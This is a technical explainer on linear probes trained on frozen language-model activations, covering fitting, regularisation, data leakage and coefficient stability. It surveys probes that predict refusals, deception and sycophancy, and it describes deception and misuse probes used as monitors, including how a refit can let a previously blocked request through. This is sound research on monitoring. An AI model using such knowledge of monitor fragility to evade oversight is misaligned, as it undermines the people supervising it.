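# Linear Probes That Predict Language Model Behaviour, and How Changes in the Data Move Their Coefficients

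## A linear classifier on a frozen language model

A linear probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input and predicts some property from them, such as whether a statement in the text is true or whether the model will refuse a request. The language model's weights stay fixed. The probe is usually a logistic regression, with one coefficient for each number in the activation, plus a constant. An analyst fits these coefficients to a training set. Refitting the probe after removing an example, correcting a label or extracting the activations slightly differently gives different coefficients. How much they change is a fairly old statistical question. It matters more now because researchers treat the coefficients as information about the language model, and some developers use probes as monitors.

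### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words, punctuation marks and fragments of words, each with a numerical identifier. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a common tokenizer that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness", with the identifiers 359, 71 and 66291. The model turns each identifier into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In every layer, an attention module brings in information from earlier tokens, so the vector for "bat" changes if "baseball" appears earlier in the text. A second module, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), then transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

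Each module adds its output to the vector that came in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write this, leaving aside a rescaling step, as

h′ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn(h_{ℓ−1}),  h_ℓ = h′ + MLP(h′),

where h_ℓ is the running total after layer ℓ, which researchers call the residual stream. An activation x is this running total at one layer and one token position, for one input. It has d numbers, where d is the width of the model. Of the four base models that Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, examined, Llama-3.1-8B has a width of 4,096, the smallest Qwen model is a little narrower at 3,584, and the two larger Qwen models reach 5,120. A single one of these numbers seldom has a clean meaning, since individual neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. That is one reason to use a weighted sum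 of all of them.

The analyst chooses which layer and token position to take the vector from. The last token of the prompt is a common choice because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token's vector can include information from the whole prompt. Tsatsos instead averaged the vectors for the last eight tokens.

### What freezing the model achieves

A frozen model's weights do not change while the analyst fits the probe. For example, *A General Multimodal Probing Framework for Data Fusion and Prediction* (2026) uses six frozen models to extract a diagnostic signal from hospital records, so the labels affect only the probe. The design also keeps the probe linear, so that any signal can be attributed to the model's representation rather than to a powerful classifier on top of it.

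Freezing the language model also makes the coefficients easier to study. The model processes n prompts once, producing a table with n rows and d columns, plus a column of labels. One can then delete a row or flip a label and refit the logistic regression thousands of times without running the language model again. Any change in the coefficients comes only from refitting the regression on the edited table. Changing the probe does not affect the language model, unless somebody uses the probe to intervene on it.

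Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced probes under that name in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They attached a linear classifier to each layer of an image classifier, trained it to predict the same classes as the network, and let no training signal pass from the probes into the network. In ResNet-50, a well-known image network, the probes misclassified 99% of images at the input and 31% at the last block. However, a probe can also do well on features that no learning has shaped. In a smaller experiment on an untrained network for handwritten digits, the probes' error still fell from 8% to 2%.

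According to Barez and colleagues, language researchers used similar classifiers from about 2015 to test whether a layer's activations contain information about syntactic categories or sentence length. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) reports that researchers first probed early transformer models such as BERT for parts of speech and verb tense, and later probed for time, space and truth.

### From a prompt to a prediction

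Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, trained probes to predict what a model will do before it does it. In one experiment, they took malicious and benign prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection, and instructed the model to refuse the malicious ones.

1. The model processes the prompt. The analyst stores the activation at its last token; in Ashok and May's main set-up this came from the 18th of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Not a word of the answer exists yet.
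2. The model writes its answer.
3. A person or a rule inspects the answer and records the label: y = 1 if the model refused, y = 0 if it complied.
4. After many prompts, the analyst fits the probe to predict y from x. Ashok and May found that fewer than a thousand examples were often enough.
5. For a new prompt, the analyst needs only the activation. The probe gives its prediction before the model has generated anything.

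Step 3 can introduce errors. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, counted an answer as a refusal if it contained one of a set of stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". This rule is easy to apply and reproducible, but it will miss refusals in unusual words and will count answers that apologise first and then comply.

What the probe computes is a score,

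s = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β_d x_d + b,

where β is the list of coefficients and b is a constant. The score is the log-odds of refusal: the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that the probe assigns to a refusal. The logistic function turns the score back into that probability:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)).

A score of zero means a probability of one half.

Suppose an activation had only three coordinates, x = (0.8, −1.5, 2.0), and the fit had produced β = (0.5, 0.4, 0.9) and b = −0.7. The score is then 0.4 − 0.6 + 1.8 − 0.7 = 0.9. The odds of refusal are e^0.9, or about 2.46 to 1, so p is about 0.71. Now suppose a refit on slightly different data lowers the third coefficient from 0.9 to 0.7 and leaves the rest unchanged. The score drops to 0.5 and the probability to about 0.62, but the probe still predicts refusal at a threshold of one half. The model's actual answer stays the same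 because the refit changes only the probe.

A change in the score affects the probability most when the score is near zero, where the logistic curve is steepest. A small change there moves the probability by about a quarter of that amount. Far from zero the curve is nearly flat, so a drop in the score from 6 to 5.6 lowers the probability only from 0.9975 to 0.9963.

Coefficients can also change without changing predictions for a geometrical reason. Tsatsos points out that the score depends only on the component of x along β, so an activation can move at right angles to β and keep its score. Likewise, β can move at right angles to an activation without changing that prompt's score. Tsatsos trained on 450 prompts, and each activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 coordinates. The training activations therefore span at most 450 dimensions, which leaves at least 3,646 in which the coefficients could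 move without changing any training prompt's score. Such a move could change the scores of new prompts, whose activations may well have components in those dimensions. Normally, though, the fit includes a penalty on large coefficients that keeps them from moving there.

### Two kinds of target

Some probes predict a fact about the text. Tsatsos's probes predict whether a prompt is labelled "safe" or "unsafe" in XSTest, which pairs questions such as "How can I kill a Python process?" with "How can I kill a person?". The labels mark which prompts a well-calibrated model should refuse, and Tsatsos did not measure any model's behaviour. Probes for truth also predict a fact about the text. Azaria and Mitchell, in work that Ashok and May describe, labelled a model's statements true or false by hand. Once a statement is written, its truth does not depend on which model processes it.

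Other probes predict the model's own later behaviour, so their labels come from what the model does. Ashok and May needed no manual labelling because they studied only behaviours they could determine from the output, such as whether the model abstained or followed a required format. For probes that predict whether the model will answer correctly, the label depends on both the model's answer and an answer key.

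Zhao and colleagues separated two easily confused targets, whether a request is harmful and whether the model will refuse it. They recorded activations in three chat models at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that the chat template adds. At each position, they computed one average activation for harmful requests that the model refused and another for harmless requests that it accepted. They then compared these averages with the activations for harmful requests that the model had accepted. At the end of the instruction, those activations mostly lay closer to the average for refused harmful requests. At the end of the template, they lay closer to the average for accepted harmless requests. This suggests that activations mainly reflect the harmfulness of the request at the first position and the model's upcoming response at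 the second.

If a training set contains only refused harmful requests and accepted harmless ones, the labels for "harmful" and "refused" are identical, so no fitting procedure can distinguish them. Only harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused separate the two labels. These exceptions are rare in a well-behaved model, so a handful of them may strongly affect the probe's direction.

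A behavioural label also depends on how one runs the model. When Zhao and colleagues left out the template's closing markers, the refusal rate on the same harmful requests fell from 100% to 85.3% for Llama-2-Chat-7B, from 96% to 58.9% for Llama-3-Instruct-8B and from 98% to 81.3% for Qwen2-Instruct-7B. If the model samples its words at random, the label is a single draw, so a prompt that the model refuses six times in ten may enter the training set as a 1 or as a 0. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) distinguishes probes for the current run from predictions about how the model would behave over many reruns.

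Even within one run, a probe for refusal may detect something narrower than the decision to refuse. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) examines a probe on Qwen3-1.7B, a small model whose refusals nearly all open with the same phrase about its knowledge cutoff. The probe direction matched the vocabulary of that phrase. A refusal is likely after this opening, but the model can still answer.

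### Three ways the training data can change

Each training example has an activation x_i, a label y_i and a weight w_i, which is normally 1. Any of these can change.

Adding, removing and reweighting examples can all be described as changes in the examples' weights. Removing an example changes its weight from 1 to 0, adding one changes it from 0 to 1, and duplicating one gives it a weight of 2. Weights can also take intermediate values, which makes it possible to use calculus. Barez and colleagues raise the weight of one example by a small amount ε and derive how the fitted parameters change. Removing the example is a larger change in the same weight.

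Changing an example's label does not change its activation. Labels change when somebody corrects a mistake, or labels the examples with a stricter judge instead of a list of stock phrases. The relabelled example stays in the training set but now pulls the fit in the opposite direction.

In the third case, the features change while the labels and weights stay the same. The analyst may take the activation from another layer or token, or the hardware may round the numbers differently. Preprocessing can also change the features. Tsatsos standardised each coordinate by subtracting its mean over the training prompts and dividing by its standard deviation. Removing one prompt shifts both quantities slightly, which changes the features of every other prompt. Removing an example is therefore purely a change of weight only if the analyst keeps the mean and standard deviation fixed.

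Real changes often combine these. A new version of the model alters the activations, and for a behavioural probe it may also alter the labels, whereas a label such as "this request is harmful" stays the same. The coefficients change only if someone refits the probe. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) describes the usual practice in deployment, in which a developer trains the probe once, under one configuration, and then applies it under whatever batch size and numerical precision the serving system uses. The features then change while the coefficients stay fixed, so any difference appears only in the scores.

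### Why stable coefficients came to matter

Alain and Bengio did not much need stable coefficients, because they measured each probe's error rate, and two probes with quite different coefficients can have the same error rate. They advised researchers who found the measurements useful not to worry too much about how close a probe came to its optimum.

Later uses put weight on the coefficients themselves. Barez and colleagues describe several. Dalvi and colleagues used the weights of a probe in 2019 to pick out individual neurons. Elazar and colleagues, in 2021, used probe directions to delete information from the activation and measured what happened to the model's behaviour. For a single direction the deletion is

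x̃ = x − (x·β/‖β‖²) β.

A different β would give different neurons in the first case and a different deletion in the second. If removing twenty training prompts would have rotated β by a large angle, the finding depends on those prompts as much as on the model. Barez and colleagues therefore include stability across random seeds and data splits in their proposed standards for probing research.

When a probe is used as a monitor, its classifications matter more than its coefficients. Khatri lists probes that detect deception, flag high-stakes conversations and watch for misuse in production. They add little compute because they reuse activations the model already computes. A large change in the direction of β may be harmless if scores near the threshold stay stable, but a small change may do damage if many prompts score close to the threshold. If an operator corrects a few labels and retrains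 the monitor, it may let through a request it used to stop, even though neither the request nor the language model has changed.

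## How the classifier is fitted

### Choosing the layer and the tokens

The analyst first decides which activations go into the table. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, describe the whole procedure for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and three behaviours: deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) and awareness that a situation is high-stakes. They fitted a quick probe at each of the model's 32 layers and compared the layers by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For each behaviour, they took the earliest layer with the highest AUROC, which was layer 12 for deception, 19 for sycophancy and 20 for high stakes.

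The choice of layer can be close to arbitrary. Probes for deception reached an AUROC of at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) chose in advance a layer at about 44% of the model's depth. When they later tried ten depths in each of three models, the AUROC at their chosen layer was on average within 0.004 of the best. Two analysts could therefore choose different layers and get equally good predictions but entirely different coefficients.

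Token position can matter more. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) examines how Qwen3-4B chooses between short-term and long-term options. It plots activations at the four tokens between the user's turn and the model's answer. The activations for the two choices overlap heavily at the first token and form separate clusters by the fourth. The plots show only the main directions of variation, so a probe might find a separation at the first token that the plots miss.

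If the analyst uses several tokens, a mask selects which ones to include. Bajwa and Poesio masked out the system prompt in their deception data because it described the assistant as honest or deceptive, which would have revealed the label. In the high-stakes data, they masked out the chat template's markers, which made up 53% of the tokens and were identical in both classes.

The analyst has to combine, or pool, the remaining tokens by taking only the last one, averaging over all of them, or training an attention module that learns how much weight to give each. Because the score is linear, averaging the tokens' scores gives the same result as scoring their average activation, so a mean-pooled probe is still an ordinary linear probe. An attention probe's token weights depend on the activations, so it is not linear and the guarantees below don't apply to it.

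The best pooling method depends on where in the text the evidence is. On high-stakes conversations from a new dataset, Bajwa and Poesio's mean-pooled logistic probe had an AUROC of 0.774, against 0.687 for the better of the two last-token probes. For sycophancy, the last-token probes did better than the mean-pooled ones, probably because the replies followed a template and differed mainly in their final word. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, also found that mean pooling worked better on one collection of datasets and the last token on another.

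### Standardising the features

Activations have very different scales in different models. Sadeghi and Becker report an average within-class variance per coordinate of about 0.01 in their Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in their Gemma model. The same penalty on large coefficients would have quite different effects in the two models. Analysts therefore usually standardise each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation σ_j, as Tsatsos did. *Ulterior Motives* (2026) follows the typical practice of computing both on the training set alone and applying them to the other data.

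Dividing each fitted coefficient by σ_j converts it back to the original units, as *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) does before comparing directions. But this doesn't undo the effect of standardising. If β_j is the coefficient in original units, the penalty on the standardised coefficients is proportional to

Σ_j σ_j² β_j².

Standardising therefore increases the penalty on a given value of β_j when coordinate j varies a lot, and this changes the direction of the fitted coefficient vector.

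### Keeping related prompts together

The analyst sets some examples aside to test the probe. Unrelated rows can be split at random between the training and test sets, but probing datasets often consist of pairs. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026), the context conflicts with the model's memory in one member of each pair but not in the other. With a random split, test accuracy at layer 8 was 0.244, far below chance, because the test set contained near-copies of training rows with the opposite label, and the probe gave them their partners' labels. When both members of each pair were kept in the same set, accuracy was 0.56.

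Leakage can also inflate a result. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) describes a probe whose data contained two rows per pair, the difference between two activations and its negative. A probe that had fitted one row would automatically get the other right, and the reported accuracy was 84.5%. Leakage lowered the score of a second probe in the same project to 21.75%, because 74% of its test replies had their partner in the training set.

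Related prompts can inflate a probe's test score when a random split puts them on both sides, even if they aren't near-copies. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) tested probes on questions about scientists. When all questions about each person were kept on the same side of the split, the AUROC of a small neural probe on Llama fell from 0.904 to 0.765. Another method's AUROC fell only from 0.917 to 0.908, so subtracting a fixed amount from random-split results would not reliably correct them.

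Rows from the same source, such as answers to one question, should stay on the same side of the train-test split. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) splits by question, checks in code that no question appears on both sides, and resamples questions rather than answers when computing confidence intervals. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) groups prompts by their shared template context. The same grouping should apply when the analyst uses held-out data to choose a layer or a penalty.

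### The loss, its gradient and its Hessian

Fitting the probe means finding the coefficients β that minimise

J(β) = −Σ_i [y_i log p_i + (1 − y_i) log(1 − p_i)] + (λ/2)‖β‖²,

where p_i is the probability that the probe assigns to the behaviour for example i. The first part charges each example minus the logarithm of the probability that the probe gave to what actually happened. If the model refused, a prediction of 0.71 costs 0.34 and a prediction of 0.05 costs 3.0. The second part is the penalty, which grows with the sum of the squared coefficients. As *Probing the Probes* (2025) points out, it corresponds to assuming in advance that the coefficients come from a normal distribution centred on zero. The constant b usually carries no penalty, and the formulas here leave it out to stay readable.

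Papers and software libraries define the strength of the penalty differently. The software library scikit-learn uses C, which is 1/λ. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) averages the first part over the N examples and adds α‖β‖², which amounts to λ = 2Nα in the notation used here. An analyst who deletes training examples and keeps α fixed therefore also lowers λ slightly.

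The gradient lists how fast the loss changes with each coefficient:

∇J(β) = Σ_i (p_i − y_i) x_i + λβ.

Each example contributes its activation, multiplied by the prediction error p_i − y_i, to the gradient. A refusal that the probe predicted with probability 0.99 contributes almost nothing, while one predicted with probability 0.05 contributes nearly its whole activation. The term λβ pulls each coefficient towards zero, and pulls larger coefficients more strongly.

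At the minimum the gradient is zero, so

β = (1/λ) Σ_i (y_i − p_i) x_i.

The fitted coefficients β are therefore a weighted sum of the training activations, with the largest weights on the examples that the probe predicts worst. Such a sum is zero in any dimension where all the training activations are zero, which is why the penalty keeps β at zero there.

The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction:

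H = Σ_i p_i(1 − p_i) x_i x_iᵀ + λI.

Here x_i x_iᵀ is a d-by-d table with the product of every pair of coordinates of x_i, and I is the identity matrix. Each example adds curvature only along its own activation. The factor p_i(1 − p_i) is 0.25 when p_i is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p_i is 0.99, so borderline examples provide most of the curvature. The term λI adds curvature λ in every direction, and it is the only source of curvature in directions orthogonal to every training activation.

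To see why the problem is convex, take any direction v other than zero. The curvature of the loss along v is

vᵀHv = Σ_i p_i(1 − p_i)(v·x_i)² + λ‖v‖².

Every term is a square multiplied by a number that is zero or positive, so the loss never curves downwards and has no local minima in which an optimiser could get stuck. If λ is positive, the curvature is at least λ‖v‖² everywhere. The loss then has exactly one minimum, so the answer doesn't depend on where the optimiser starts. Without the penalty, the loss is flat along any v at right angles to all the activations, so a solution, if one exists, isn't unique.

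An optimiser may stop before it reaches the minimum of the loss. *Ulterior Motives* uses L-BFGS, which approximates the curvature of the loss from successive gradients, with a limit of 1,000 iterations. EleutherAI found that L-BFGS gave better mean-pooled probes than AdamW, the usual optimiser for neural networks. With the same convex loss, both should eventually reach the same coefficients, so AdamW had probably not converged.

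### More coordinates than examples

Probes often have thousands of coordinates and only hundreds of training examples. When the number of examples n is smaller than the number of coordinates d, the n activations are normally linearly independent, and one can then solve for coefficients that produce any chosen n scores exactly. A probe can therefore classify the training set perfectly even if the labels are random, so perfect training accuracy in this setting is little evidence that the labels are related to the activations. In *Probing the Probes*, logistic regression perfectly separated the training data for all 148 concepts tested.

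Perfect separation also means that the unpenalised loss has no minimum. With a single coordinate and two examples, a refusal at x = 1 and a compliance at x = −1, the loss is 2 log(1 + e^(−β)), which is 0.63 at β = 1, 0.013 at β = 5 and 0.00009 at β = 10. The loss keeps falling as β grows, so an optimiser returns whatever value it had reached when it stopped. Adding a penalty makes the solution finite, with β = 0.67 for λ = 1, 2.13 for λ = 0.1 and 3.91 for λ = 0.01.

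With several coordinates, λ affects the direction of β as well as its length. Suppose first that λ is very large. The coefficients are then close to zero, and the constant b makes every p_i roughly equal to π, the share of positive examples. Putting this into the formula for β at the minimum gives

β ≈ (nπ(1 − π)/λ)(μ₁ − μ₀),

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations of the positive and negative examples. A heavily penalised logistic probe thus points along the difference between the class means, to which every training example contributes.

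Sadeghi and Becker note that as the penalty strength λ approaches zero, a logistic probe on separable data tends towards the maximum-margin direction, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Only those examples determine the direction, so small movements of any others don't change it. λ therefore controls how much the direction reflects the whole training set rather than a few borderline prompts.

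### Choosing λ

Analysts usually choose λ by how well the probe predicts held-out examples. In five-fold cross-validation, they divide the training set into five parts, fit on four, score the fifth, and repeat until they have scored every part. EleutherAI compared four penalty strengths this way. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* tunes the penalty on a separate development set. Other studies fix a value without tuning it. *Ulterior Motives* sets C to 1, and Bajwa and Poesio took λ = 10 from earlier work on deception probes.

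Validation selects λ for good predictions, but many values may predict about equally well. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, ran into this problem with a truth probe. They used activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model processed factual statements under an instruction to deceive. They wanted to know which features of the activation the probe relied on most. An earlier team's code included a logistic probe fitted without a penalty.

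In an appendix, Tiwari and colleagues refitted this probe with C at 1, 0.1 and 0.01. Training accuracy stayed between 0.980 and 1.000. They then compared the 30 features with the largest weights in each version with the top 30 in the unpenalised probe, using the Jaccard index, which is the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either. The index was 0.62, 0.43 and 0.07, which corresponds to 23, 18 and 4 shared features. An analyst who used the strongest penalty (C = 0.01) would therefore have named almost entirely different features from one who used none, and neither could have detected this from training accuracy.

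Tiwari and colleagues concluded that the features this probe relies on are not well defined unless one fixes λ arbitrarily, so they left the probe out of their main analysis. That decision seems right for their purpose, but the evidence comes from only one model and one layer. They also report accuracy on the training data, but held-out accuracy might have favoured one of the penalties. When many features have similar weights, the top 30 can change a lot, so the overlap between the lists may exaggerate how far the probe's direction rotated.

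Their replacement has no λ. It reverses the regression, predicting the activation from the statement's truth and from whether the statement is affirmative or negated, and keeps the part associated with truth. If true and false statements are balanced across the two forms, this amounts to a difference of class means. This avoids an arbitrary choice of λ, but the choice of method also affects the direction, which ends up close to the one an extremely strong penalty would have given.

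### Class means and discriminant analysis

The two main alternatives to logistic regression have explicit formulas. The difference of means is μ₁ − μ₀. Linear discriminant analysis multiplies this difference by Σ⁻¹, where Σ is the pooled within-class covariance matrix. Σ measures how much each coordinate varies among examples with the same label, and which coordinates vary together.

| Method | Direction | When it is the right model | Correlated coordinates |
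|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | μ₁ − μ₀ | Both classes are normal clouds, equally spread in every direction | Ignores the correlation |
| Linear discriminant analysis | Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀) | Both classes are normal clouds of the same shape | Corrects for it, if Σ has an inverse |
| Logistic regression | The β that minimises J(β) | The log-odds are linear in the activation | Corrects for it, to a degree that depends on λ |

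For example, suppose that refusals average 1 higher than compliances on the first coordinate and 0.5 higher on the second, and that within each class both coordinates have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The difference of means is (1, 0.5), and the correction in discriminant analysis changes it to (1.67, −0.83), a direction 53 degrees away. The second coefficient is negative, even though refusals are higher on that coordinate, because the two coordinates share most of their noise and subtracting some of the second cancels part of the noise in the first. If both classes are normally distributed, the correction raises the AUROC from 0.73 to 0.79.

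The negative coefficient is therefore not evidence that refusals are low on the second coordinate. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls a probe's direction a "filter", the direction from which the concept is easiest to read, and the difference of means a "pattern", the direction in which activations move when the concept changes. The two agree when both classes have the same covariance and vary equally in all directions, a special case described in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025).

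Discriminant analysis has its own problem with too few examples. When there are fewer examples than coordinates, the estimated Σ has no inverse. Sadeghi and Becker therefore use

(Σ + cI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀),

where the positive constant c plays a role similar to λ. As c grows, the direction approaches the difference of means. As c shrinks to zero it does not approach the true discriminant direction if Σ has no inverse. It approaches the part of μ₁ − μ₀ along which the training examples of each class don't vary at all. Every training refusal then has the same score, and so does every compliance. This looks like a spectacular separation, but new examples will vary in that direction.

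*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) applied all three methods to the same behaviour. Llama-3.1-8B received a system prompt and a user message with conflicting instructions, such as one to answer in JSON and one to answer in plain prose. Each method used the last token of the prompt to predict which instruction the model would follow. At each method's best layer, balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on the two outcomes, was 0.81 for the difference of means, 0.92 for logistic regression and 0.97 for discriminant analysis with a tiny constant added to Σ.

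The three directions had little in common. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. Its absolute value, averaged over layers, was 0.02 between the difference of means and discriminant analysis, 0.07 between the difference of means and logistic regression, and 0.30 between discriminant analysis and logistic regression. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions would average about 0.01, so the first pair was barely more alike than random directions. Part of the disagreement may arise because Σ is hard to estimate from only 5,000 examples with 4,096 coordinates, and inverting it can magnify the noise.

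The difference of means seems to be a weaker classifier than the other two probes, although Balp-Straffon and colleagues describe all three as equivalent. A classifier given only the type of conflict, the style of the two prompts and which instruction was in the system prompt reached 0.80. The other two methods clearly improve on that score, but the difference of means barely does.

The most accurate method can differ between settings. Bajwa and Poesio found that, on data from outside the training distribution, logistic regression was best at detecting deception and high stakes, while the difference of means was best at detecting sycophancy.

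### When a linear model of behaviour is reasonable

Logistic regression assumes that the log-odds of the behaviour are a linear function of the activation. This isn't obviously true, since the activation still passes through many non-linear layers before the model answers. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives two arguments for the assumption in an appendix.

The first uses a Taylor expansion. Let g(x) be the true log-odds of the behaviour given the activation x, and let x* be a reference point, such as the midpoint between the class means. If g is smooth, then

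g(x) = g(x*) + w·(x − x*) + R(x),

where w is the gradient of g at x*. The first two terms are exactly what a linear probe can represent. The remainder R(x) is the error of the linear model, and it satisfies

|R(x)| ≤ (L/2)‖x − x*‖²,

where L is an upper bound on the curvature of g in the region. If g were exactly linear, L would be zero. Since the logistic curve is never steeper than one quarter, the error in the probability is at most a quarter of the error in the log-odds.

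Suppose L is 0.1. At a distance of 2 from the reference point, the log-odds are off by at most 0.2 and the probability by at most 0.05. At a distance of 6, the bounds are 1.8 and 0.45, which are too loose to be useful. Real distances may be much larger, since a standardised activation with 4,096 coordinates typically lies about 64 from the mean. The bound covers the worst case, so a linear model can still work well at such distances if g curves little where the data are. Wang and colleagues' derivation does not specify L, so it gives a condition under which a linear probe would be accurate but does not show that any given behaviour meets it.

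The argument also requires the probability of the behaviour to stay strictly between 0 and 1. If the activation completely determined whether the model refuses, the true log-odds would be infinite and could not be expanded.

Wang and colleagues' second argument assumes that the activations in both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance Σ, but not that the activations are close together. Bayes' rule then makes the log-odds exactly linear in the activations, with coefficients Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀). This is the discriminant direction, which an unpenalised logistic regression would also find with enough data. If the covariances differ, a quadratic term remains and no linear probe can represent the log-odds exactly.

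Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that activations for time horizons from seconds to centuries lie along a curved surface, but a probe at layer 26 still predicted with 99.2% accuracy whether the model preferred the short or long term. A linear probe may therefore predict a binary choice very well even when the model represents the underlying quantity non-linearly.

The expansion is in the activation. It compares two activations, x* and x, from the same language model and doesn't involve the probe's training set. L is the curvature of the behaviour's log-odds as x varies, and H is the Hessian of the training loss as β varies. A small L therefore doesn't guarantee that the coefficients respond smoothly to a deleted prompt or a corrected label. Showing that they do requires a different expansion, which differentiates the fitted coefficients with respect to the data.

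## Which behaviours have been predicted, and whether the classifier shows their cause

How much a shift in a probe's coefficients matters depends on how well the probe originally predicted the model's behaviour and on whether anyone treats the coefficients as an explanation of that behaviour. Researchers have trained probes to predict refusals, final answers, formatting errors, correctness, tool calls and lies. Most of these probes do much better than chance, but some barely beat a classifier that is given only the prompt text. Few studies have tested whether the probe direction helps cause the behaviour.

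### Answers, refusals and formats

Ashok and May also used probes to predict the answers that Llama-3.1-8B gives after writing out its reasoning. They used 27 text classification datasets, including multiple-choice questions, sentiment analysis and fact verification. The probe uses the activation at the last token of the prompt to predict which answer the model will eventually choose, whether or not that answer is right. If the probe is confident enough, the system returns the prediction and the model writes nothing. Otherwise the model reasons and then answers.

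This reduced computation by 65% on average, and no dataset lost more than 1.34 percentage points of accuracy. Average accuracy rose by about half a point. Ashok and May attribute this to the probe's tendency to mispredict the model's answer on prompts that the model would have got wrong anyway, so a misprediction often does no harm. When they tested the probes on datasets left out of the training data, computation fell by 81% and accuracy by an average of 2.3 points.

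The probe made a prediction only when it was confident, and how often it did so depended heavily on the behaviour. It predicted whether the model would refuse or comply on 83% of the WildJailbreak prompts, and made predictions on 44% and 15% of the questions in two collections that mix answerable and unanswerable ones. At least 90% of these predictions were right. When predicting whether the answer would follow a required JSON format, the probe abstained on every prompt in one of three datasets. When predicting whether the model would be unsure of its answer, it typically made predictions on only about 4% of prompts.

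### Setting a threshold for abstaining

Ashok and May set the confidence threshold on a separate validation set. They take the lowest probability q such that, among validation prompts where the probe's preferred outcome has a probability of at least q, the probe is right at least 90% of the time. Suppose there are twelve validation prompts, sorted by that probability:

| Probability | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
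|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction right? | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Share right from here up | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

The lowest threshold that meets the target is 0.79. If the probe gives a new prompt a 0.84 probability of refusal, the system predicts a refusal. At 0.70 it abstains and lets the model answer.

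Ashok and May call this conformal prediction, but the standard conformal threshold works differently. For each validation prompt, one computes 1 minus the probability that the probe gave to what actually happened. With n prompts and a tolerated error rate ε, the cut-off is the k-th smallest of these values, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. With n = 12 and ε = 0.1, k is 12, so the cut-off is the largest value, 0.93, which comes from the confident mistake in the fifth column. For a new prompt, one keeps every outcome with a probability of at least 1 − 0.93 = 0.07. At 0.84, both refusal and compliance survive, so the probe abstains. It commits to an outcome only above 0.93.

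If the validation prompts and the new prompt are exchangeable, for example because they are random draws from the same source, the standard method guarantees that the retained outcomes include the true one with a probability of at least 90%. But that probability also covers prompts for which the method retains both outcomes and so can't be wrong. If the method retains a single outcome for only half of the prompts, up to 20% of those predictions could be wrong without violating the guarantee.

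Ashok and May base their threshold on the more useful quantity, accuracy on the predictions the probe actually makes, but the guarantee they cite doesn't apply to this threshold. They pick it because it reached 90% on the validation set, so its accuracy on new prompts will tend to be somewhat lower. In the example, the threshold rests on nine correct predictions out of ten, and a 95% confidence interval for the true accuracy would start at about 56%. A validation set with hundreds of prompts reduces this problem considerably, and their test results were mostly close to the target. Refitting the probe changes its coefficients and therefore its probabilities, so the analyst has to calibrate either threshold again after a refit.

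### Whether the answer will be correct

Ashok and May's probes failed to predict whether the model would get a multiple-choice question wrong. Ashok and May suggest that predicting this would require knowledge the model lacks. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) also found that a model's choice is easier to predict than the correct answer. Probes for the option the model would choose were often more than 90% accurate. Probes for the correct option were less accurate, but still more accurate than the model's own answers.

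Open-ended questions have given better results. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (*No Answer Needed*, 2025) asked six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters roughly 60,000 trivia questions. They stored the activation at the last token of each question and computed the difference between the mean activations for questions the model answered correctly and those it answered incorrectly. On held-out trivia questions, this direction had an AUROC between 0.73 and 0.83, depending on the model. Without retraining, it reached 0.73 to 0.88 on questions about which country a city is in and 0.78 to 0.86 on simple arithmetic. On GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, it was close to chance, at 0.50 to 0.60.

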